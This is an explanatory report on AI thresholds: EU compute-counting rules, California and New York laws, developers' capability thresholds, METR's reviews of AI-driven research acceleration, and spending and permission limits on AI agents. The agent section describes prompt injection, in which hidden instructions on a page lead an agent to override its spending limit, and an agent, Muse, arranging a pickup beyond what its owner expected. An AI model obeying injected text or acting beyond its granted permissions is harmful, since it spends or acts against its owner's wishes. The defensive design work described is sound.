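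The AI Office prefers to use what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff discuss a provider's practices with the provider. If that fails, it can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require safeguards or have the model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

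*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the office may use some of these powers. Officials can ask for as much access to a model as the provider's employees have, including source code and parameters. They can have the provider switch off logging that would record what they test. In urgent cases they can keep a model off the market over an apparent infringement, before they open proceedings that could lead to a fine. A provider that receives preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to reply.

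The office has a small staff to exercise these strong powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the office does not yet have to enforce the rules for every model above the threshold.

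### Two ways to count

A provider may estimate its training compute by any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission's guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method starts from what the chips did:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak they achieved. Utilisation is well below 100% in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

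The architecture-based method starts from the work that training required. For large dense language models, it uses the same approximation that gave V4-Pro's figure:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. D counts a token every time the model sees it, so in one of the Commission's examples 61 billion tokens, used 164 times each, count as about 10 trillion.

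Take a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. The second formula gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 4% below the line. Now suppose the developer trained it on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and utilisation was 40%. The first formula gives the same total after about 28 days. But if utilisation was really 42%, the total was 1.01 × 10^25 and the model was over the line.

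The 30% tolerance is much wider than that. Around an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24, it runs from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25, so an acceptable estimate could still put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, which would at least let officials see how close a model was to the threshold.

The developer in the example might also generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. If it uses 10^24 FLOP for this and keeps the data private, its total rises to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP and it has to notify the Commission. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of the same size would produce about 2.5 trillion tokens with that much computation. Discarded text also counts. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the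 computation for all 100.

| Count towards 10^25 FLOP | No need to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and adversarial testing that do not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose parameters the developer merged into this one or used as its starting point | Training the parent models used in distillation |
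| As a general rule, other computation that contributed to the model's capabilities | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of the count because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Under the distillation exclusion, DeepSeek may not have to count the fine-tuning of the specialist models that served as parents for V4-Pro, though it would have to count the distillation itself. The Commission says the list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

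The table applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 indicator, providers count only the computation that directly updates parameters, so they leave out the computation used to generate private synthetic data.

The EU also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The American chip-export score adjusts for precision, so a chip that is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit gets the same score for both. Under the EU's hardware formula, an hour of 8-bit training on that chip counts as twice as many operations as an hour of 16-bit training at the same utilisation. But the 8-bit training should finish in half the time, so the total for a given model stays about the same.

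### Advice to the Commission on counting

In 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by four outside experts, Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla. The study covers measurement in much more detail than the Centre for the Governance of AI's research summary, which has the same main title.

Under the study's test, computation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

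The second question matters for systems that learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching ahead to choose each move, and about 10^11 FLOP learning from that move. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation. The study would count the search too, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that made them.

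The study would count less compute for ordinary synthetic data than the Commission does. In one common technique, a developer collects answers from several models, has a strong model grade them, and trains its own model to prefer the better ones. The study treats the answers and grades as largely reusable, like any other dataset, and would leave out the compute used to make them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate the answers if it keeps them private. The Commission's rule seems closer to the Act, whose introductory text includes synthetic data generation in the total.

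*Training Compute Thresholds* also proposes requiring providers to use both estimation methods and take the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product). Across 23 models, the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the hardware figure for the 200-billion-parameter model were 1.4 times the parameter figure, it would be 1.34 × 10^25 and the geometric mean would be 1.14 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, however, the provider can report the lower figure if it honestly believes that figure is accurate enough.

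To reduce paperwork, the study proposes letting providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute. It argues that an error of this size hardly matters when regulators set thresholds a factor of ten apart. This exemption is reasonable for a model at 4 × 10^25, but it would not work well close to the threshold. In the example, the synthetic data is only 9% of the total but decides whether the duties apply.

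### When to notify, and how to check the figure

The study estimates that a developer can be fairly certain it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before its final pre-training run begins. It recommends a first notification once the developer has decided how much compute to use, which it estimates happens three to four weeks before training. The developer would then file a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final.

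The Act's two-week limit allows the first notice to come later than that. If a developer becomes certain a week before training and then uses the full two weeks, the Commission learns of the run a week after it starts, when the 28-day run in the example would be a quarter complete. An earlier notice would give officials more time to prepare an evaluation, but they could learn little from it about the risks of a model that does not yet exist.

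*Training Compute Thresholds* suggests checking a declared figure by comparing the provider's two estimates. The hardware estimate normally covers everything the machines did, so it is a rough upper limit, and a large gap between the two could mean that something was left out. This check should catch mistakes better than fraud, because both estimates come from the provider.

Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, since they have records of how much computing their customers use. According to the study, they may resist on confidentiality grounds, and the AI Act does not clearly authorise officials to obtain the records. These records would also not cover developers that train in their own data centres.

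Finding an undeclared training run is harder. The study suggests measures such as requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of big computing clusters and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such investigations would catch only large discrepancies, because Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are rough. The study also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, and when enforcement began, the European Commission announced a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers.

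### The American lines at 10^26

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example would need more than 83 trillion training tokens to cross that threshold, about ten times as many as it used.

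SB 53 sets a second threshold, based on revenue, for its heavier duties. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law's fines apply only to large developers.

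When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, the bill's second test was a $100 million threshold for a developer's spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's $500 million revenue test instead. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers.

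Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations before either state did. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ESM3, the protein model that falls well below the EU's threshold, would have exceeded this one by a factor of about ten.

The Order also required reports on large computing clusters, which it defined as machines in one data centre with fast connections and a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in 11 or 12 days. The reports let the government see who could train a model above the threshold, whether or not they had done so. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department issued a permanent rule. The department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finalised the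 rule when President Trump revoked the Order.

| Rule | Measure | Unit of account | Line | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute | One model | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model and reduce risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training operations; revenue | One model; a developer and its affiliates | 10^26 operations; $500 million a year for heavier duties | Publish transparency reports; report incidents; large developers publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
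| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training operations; revenue | One model; a developer and its affiliates | 10^26 operations; $500 million a year for heavier duties | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training operations; peak speed | One model; one cluster | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | None in the Order itself; the law behind it, the Defense Production Act, allows a $10,000 fine or a year in prison |

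The penalties differ more than the thresholds do. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine would matter little to a large developer, so the California law relies more on publicity and the damage to a developer's reputation if it breaks a published commitment.

California also has no equivalent of the EU's notification requirement, so a developer that crosses 10^26 operations does not have to send the state its compute figure. The first public sign of the model may be the transparency report released with it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but the state has no routine way to learn that a developer has stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations or has miscounted.

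## Capability thresholds in developers' safety policies

The largest developers have their own safety policies, which depend on what a finished model can do rather than on the amount of computation used to build it. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards if it decides from the results that a model has that ability. These promises are known as if-then commitments. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, argued for such policies in 2023. Its *Updates* page links to a list of those published by companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

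A capability threshold is a written description of something a model might be able to do. Developers can't count ability the way they count computing operations, so they have to choose tests and decide which results would show that a model fits the description. Two companies could adopt the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table compares it with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have changed some of the wording since then, because developers revise these documents often.

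| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber | No threshold | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
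| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace for reasons likely linked to automation | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates; a separate level covers full automation of a research team |

The biology thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could already do, so the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has a second, higher biology threshold for novel weapons, for which it compares its models with a world where the best AI is from 2023. An older baseline keeps developers from judging a new model harmless merely because last year's model was almost as dangerous.

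Anthropic's higher threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop such weapons. Such a model would let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help and still fall short of this threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

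Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so no level of hacking ability triggers a decision by itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd but acknowledges an argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant a threshold.

The AI research thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI's "High" level concerns help to individual researchers, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind look at the pace of progress. A good assistant could save every researcher hours a day but barely change that pace if experiments still had to wait for chips. One way to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is for a generation of model improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

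### Decisions, reviews and late safeguards

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They share the decision afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other companies' models already create.

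Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies review a safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable. At each company, the people who make the decision are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

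Outside reviewers can reduce this conflict of interest if they see enough information and can publish freely. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The trust can request a review at other times but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so for the August report.

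METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But as long as a company has a veto, the reviews that are published may be more favourable than all the reviews written.

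Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discloses where it has redacted text, and shows the full version to at least 200 employees. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish most of their test results in documents that accompany new models. Outside groups also test some models before release, as METR did in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

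A model may cross a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace.

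For models that cross the AI research threshold, Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and strong evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, in which case it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing, but it has not promised to.

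OpenAI's April 2025 framework required adequate safeguards before High-level models were released. Critical-level models also needed them during development. The framework let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company could release a model that had reached a threshold only after approving its safety case.

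### From a sentence to a test result

The wording of Anthropic's lower biology threshold has changed little in several years. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon. To assess Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic combined several kinds of indirect evidence, because no ethical experiment could test this directly.

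In expert probing, specialists question a model at length and judge whether it gives accurate help that would be hard to find elsewhere. They can follow up on a suspicious answer, but their judgements are difficult to compare between models.

Task suites make models easier to compare because every model gets the same questions. One suite, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test in 2025. A high score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but not how much a novice could achieve with the model's help.

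Human uplift studies match the threshold's wording more closely. In Anthropic's study, one group used only the internet to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and another also had Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. Graders gave the first group an average score of 25% and the second 63%. The uplift is the second score divided by the first, about 2.5.

Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk and that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. The result was narrowly within the acceptable range. The groups were small, and writing a plan is very different from building a weapon, so the true effect on a determined novice could have been larger or smaller than the measured ratio.

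Anthropic had ruled out the possibility that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, even though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. These protections include automated filters that block dangerous biology questions and stronger security against theft of the model.

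Under this approach, a developer restricts a model unless it is clearly safe. The developer will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it does not have to wait for proof of danger that may come only after an attack. The approach also becomes more burdensome as models improve, because fewer of them are clearly safe.

Anthropic treated the same kind of uncertainty differently in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold. It determined that the model had not, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, one of the additional duties that the policy imposed only above the threshold.

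### Deciding when to test again

A developer can't respond to an ability until it tests for it, so early policies also set thresholds for when to repeat the tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests each time effective compute grew by a factor of four, or after three months of improvements to an existing model. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a model trained with twice as many operations and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

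The policy also called for a safety margin. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at an effective compute of D. With a sixfold margin, the tests had to raise the alarm at D/6. A model just below that level would pass, and the next tests would come when effective compute had grown fourfold, at

4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67 D.

The developer would then discover the problem with a third of the distance to D left. If it had waited for tenfold growth, the next tests would have come at 1.67 D, too late to prepare. A good capability test is therefore of little use if the re-testing threshold is too high.

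Other developers chose different testing intervals. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed in its 2024 framework to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind also set alert thresholds below its capability thresholds. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold.

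Anthropic's calculation was valid only if abilities grew predictably with effective compute. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also found that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not make such predictions confidently. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

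In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to give staff more time for each round. It also replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement for informal estimates. Its current policy has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule and decides when a new model is different enough to need an additional analysis.

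### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

The most closely watched capability threshold of 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI development. If each model helped build a better one, dangerous abilities could appear faster than staff could test for them or prepare safeguards. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress showed a "dramatic acceleration".

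Dramatic acceleration requires three conditions to hold at once. First, Anthropic must see AI capabilities improving, or expect them to improve, at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it saw before AI gave such help. Second, automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

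Doubling the rate of progress squares the annual growth factor of effective compute. More generally, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, a speed-up of s changes that factor to g^s. In the policy's example, normal growth is ninefold a year, so doubling the rate makes it 81-fold, and a speed-up of 1.4 would make it about 22-fold.

METR had already criticised how Anthropic assessed this risk. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

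Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

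METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. It also thought the public report understated the acceleration. "Less than two" accurately described 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

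On the same day, METR published a wider study of the pace of AI development at Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

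The public evidence comes mainly from a score that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa and Lorica (2026) report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates vary widely with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the composite score | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
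| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic employees' informal estimates of how much faster they work | About 12 |

The last figure measures something different from the others, since an engineer may write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and many quick experiments produce nothing useful. METR gave these answers little weight. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

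Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers, which is plausible because competitors would want to copy details of how AI speeds up research. This threshold is unusually hard to verify in public because the best evidence that a company has crossed it may also be the most sensitive.

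METR staff differed in how they interpreted the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the study with Anthropic's policy and thought the dramatic acceleration threshold had probably already been crossed. The 1.4 estimate is evidence against this. The threshold also requires that the trend will lead to further acceleration, which even a firm estimate of two would not establish.

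Five days later, Anthropic announced its own decision in an amended filing for its planned public share sale. It had determined that it met the threshold, and said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall pace of its progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's overall progress and the card concerns one model.

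Letting expectations count can help a company act in time, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. In a version of the filing from 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them or when, and that Anthropic's redactions from METR's study included forecasts for future models.

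Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, its plans at this point include recording and analysing all critical AI development work, running ambitious security projects and testing its models systematically for harmful goals. Anthropic recommends much stronger protections for the industry as a whole, including against its own senior staff misusing the models, but does not promise to adopt them alone. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications of its decision.

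Anthropic's duty to get an external review, like its commitments to delay, applies to a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model that it concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. A finding about the company's expected pace does not clearly put any existing model in that category. The finding could still matter if Anthropic is in the lead and no competitor is close, because the commitment that applies then also covers models it will "imminently" develop.

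Faster progress also weakens reviews held on a fixed schedule. Effective compute triples in six months if it grows ninefold a year, but increases ninefold in that time if it grows 81-fold a year. Under Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, new tests would automatically have been due after about four months at the faster rate, instead of nearly eight. Now the company has to recognise when a model is significantly more capable and needs an analysis before the next scheduled report.

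### How far the law binds developers

Developers wrote these policies voluntarily, but California's SB 53 makes parts of them enforceable. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

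California does not choose the thresholds or say how cautious they must be. Under the law, a developer cannot quietly ignore its current framework, but it can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

A developer's best-known safety policy may not be the one that is legally enforceable. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. However, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that concealed an alarming test result could violate that rule, but one that described an uncertain estimate optimistically probably would not.

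The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about what these policies must contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its safety and security chapter, which commits them to define risk tiers by model capability, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The chapter covers cyberattacks, so Anthropic has to address them in Europe even though its own policy has no cyber threshold.

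Signatories also give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model before release, and they update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies whether or not a company signs the code. A developer that weakens its framework has to explain the change publicly in California, and in Europe it may also have to persuade officials who can demand access to the model and restrict its sale.

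Anthropic's November determination has some legal force of a different kind because the company made it in a securities filing. Under American law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over material misstatements in the final version of such a filing. That gives Anthropic a reason to report accurately whether it has met the threshold, but the law protects shareholders from financial losses and does not require the company to add safeguards.

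## Spending and permission limits on AI agents

A capability threshold affects whether a developer releases a model, and with what safeguards. Once someone uses the model as an agent, agent limits control what it may spend and do from day to day. Consumers as well as businesses now need these limits. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots, its always-on personal agents, to Plus subscribers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had previously restricted them to the more expensive Pro plan, partly because they use so much computing power.

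### Kinds of limit

Most spending limits combine a few simple rules. A per-payment cap limits the size of each payment, and a period cap limits the total over a day or a month. An approval step sends payments above a certain amount to a person for review instead of refusing them. A payee list restricts whom the agent can pay.

Period caps differ in when the count restarts. FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)* describes a cap that resets on the first day of each calendar month. With a cap of $1,000, an agent could spend $1,000 on 31 January and another $1,000 the next day. A rolling cap has no reset date, because it counts back from the moment of each payment. If the cap is L and the period is w, a payment of v at time t is within the limit when

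v + Σ v_i ≤ L, over the payments v_i made since t − w.

Many actions have no price, so owners control them with permission classes, such as reading, writing, deleting and sending. For each class, the owner can allow the actions, block them or require approval. Actions that are harder to undo usually deserve stricter settings. An owner can often restore an earlier version of a document, but can't recall an email that someone has read. Even reading carries some risk, because a web page or message may contain text meant to manipulate the agent.

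A class can also cover actions with very different consequences. Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had given Meta's personal agent, Muse, standing permission to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard while Robb was away. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without it. Robb had expected Muse to ask him before arranging a visit, but the software handled the arrangement as an ordinary reply.

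### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a company's agent buys from suppliers through a payment service, and the company has set three rules. The service blocks payments to anyone who is not on a list of suppliers. It also blocks any payment that would take the total for the past 24 hours above $1,500. It sends any other payment above $500 to a manager for approval.

The agent decides to buy a software licence and sends the service a request naming the supplier, the item and the price. The service first confirms which agent sent the request, usually by its secret key, because different agents may have different limits. It then checks the supplier against the list, adds the price to the 24-hour total and compares the price with $500. These checks are simple arithmetic and take milliseconds.

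| Request | Supplier on the list? | Amount | 24-hour total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Yes | $490 | $490 | Pays |
| Monday, 11:00 | Yes | $650 | $1,140 | Asks the manager, who agrees at 11:20 |
| Monday, 14:00 | No | $40 | $1,180 | Refuses |
| Monday, 16:00 | Yes | $450 | $1,590 | Refuses |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Yes | $450 | $1,100 | Pays |

The service refuses $450 on Monday afternoon but pays it on Tuesday, because by then the $490 payment is more than 24 hours old.

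The $650 request is harder to handle because the agent can keep making smaller payments while the manager decides. The service should therefore either set aside $650 or check the total again at 11:20. The manager's approval should also apply only to that supplier, item and price, so that it doesn't cover a higher price if the price rises before the service pays.

When a request passes, the service transfers the money or gives the seller a card number to charge, then records the payment and updates the total. The agent gets an error message if the request fails. The company should decide in advance what happens next, since an agent told only that its request failed may try again.

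### Where the limit is enforced

The easiest way to limit an agent is to give it an instruction, such as never to spend more than $500 without asking. A good model will usually follow the instruction, but nothing stops the payment if it doesn't. The model might misread a monthly price as an annual one, stop following the instruction during a long task, or have no record of what other agents have already spent from the same budget. It might also be the target of a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a product page. If the attack works, the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of applying the limit.

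An enforced limit is built into separate software that the agent has to go through and can't change. Meta built its AI agent Muse this way, assuming that the agent may be under attack (Sheasha, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, 2026). Muse runs in an isolated part of a virtual computer, without access to the user's real passwords. All its contact with the outside world goes through a program called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta still expects mistakes, and offers up to $130,000 to researchers who report a successful prompt injection affecting one user.

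A wallet can enforce limits even if the application fails. Fireblocks, which stores digital assets for companies, keeps the private keys that authorise payments and signs each payment only if it meets the customer's rules. Fireblocks warns in its documentation that the agent's own code contains no cap on individual payments or on their total. Fireblocks still applies the customer's rules if an attacker takes over the machine running the agent.

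For card payments, the limit can be built into the card. The payment company Stripe gives Muse a virtual card that works once, for the approved purchase, when a business does not accept Stripe's own wallet, Link. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a similar single-use payment credential with a maximum amount and an expiry date.

A card network or bank can refuse any charge above $500, whichever program requested it, but it normally doesn't see what is being bought, so it can't tell whether a $490 payment is for the right licence. The application has more information about the task but controls only the payments that go through it. An owner who wants to control both the amount and the purpose therefore needs checks in more than one place. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the retailer should also compare each purchase with a signed record of what the user authorised, even when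 the application has broader access to the user's account.

### What different products count

MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a rolling 24-hour limit on the dollar value leaving an agent's cryptocurrency wallet. MetaMask simulates a transaction before signing it to estimate how much would leave the wallet. If the transaction would exceed the limit, MetaMask asks the owner to approve it with two-factor authentication.

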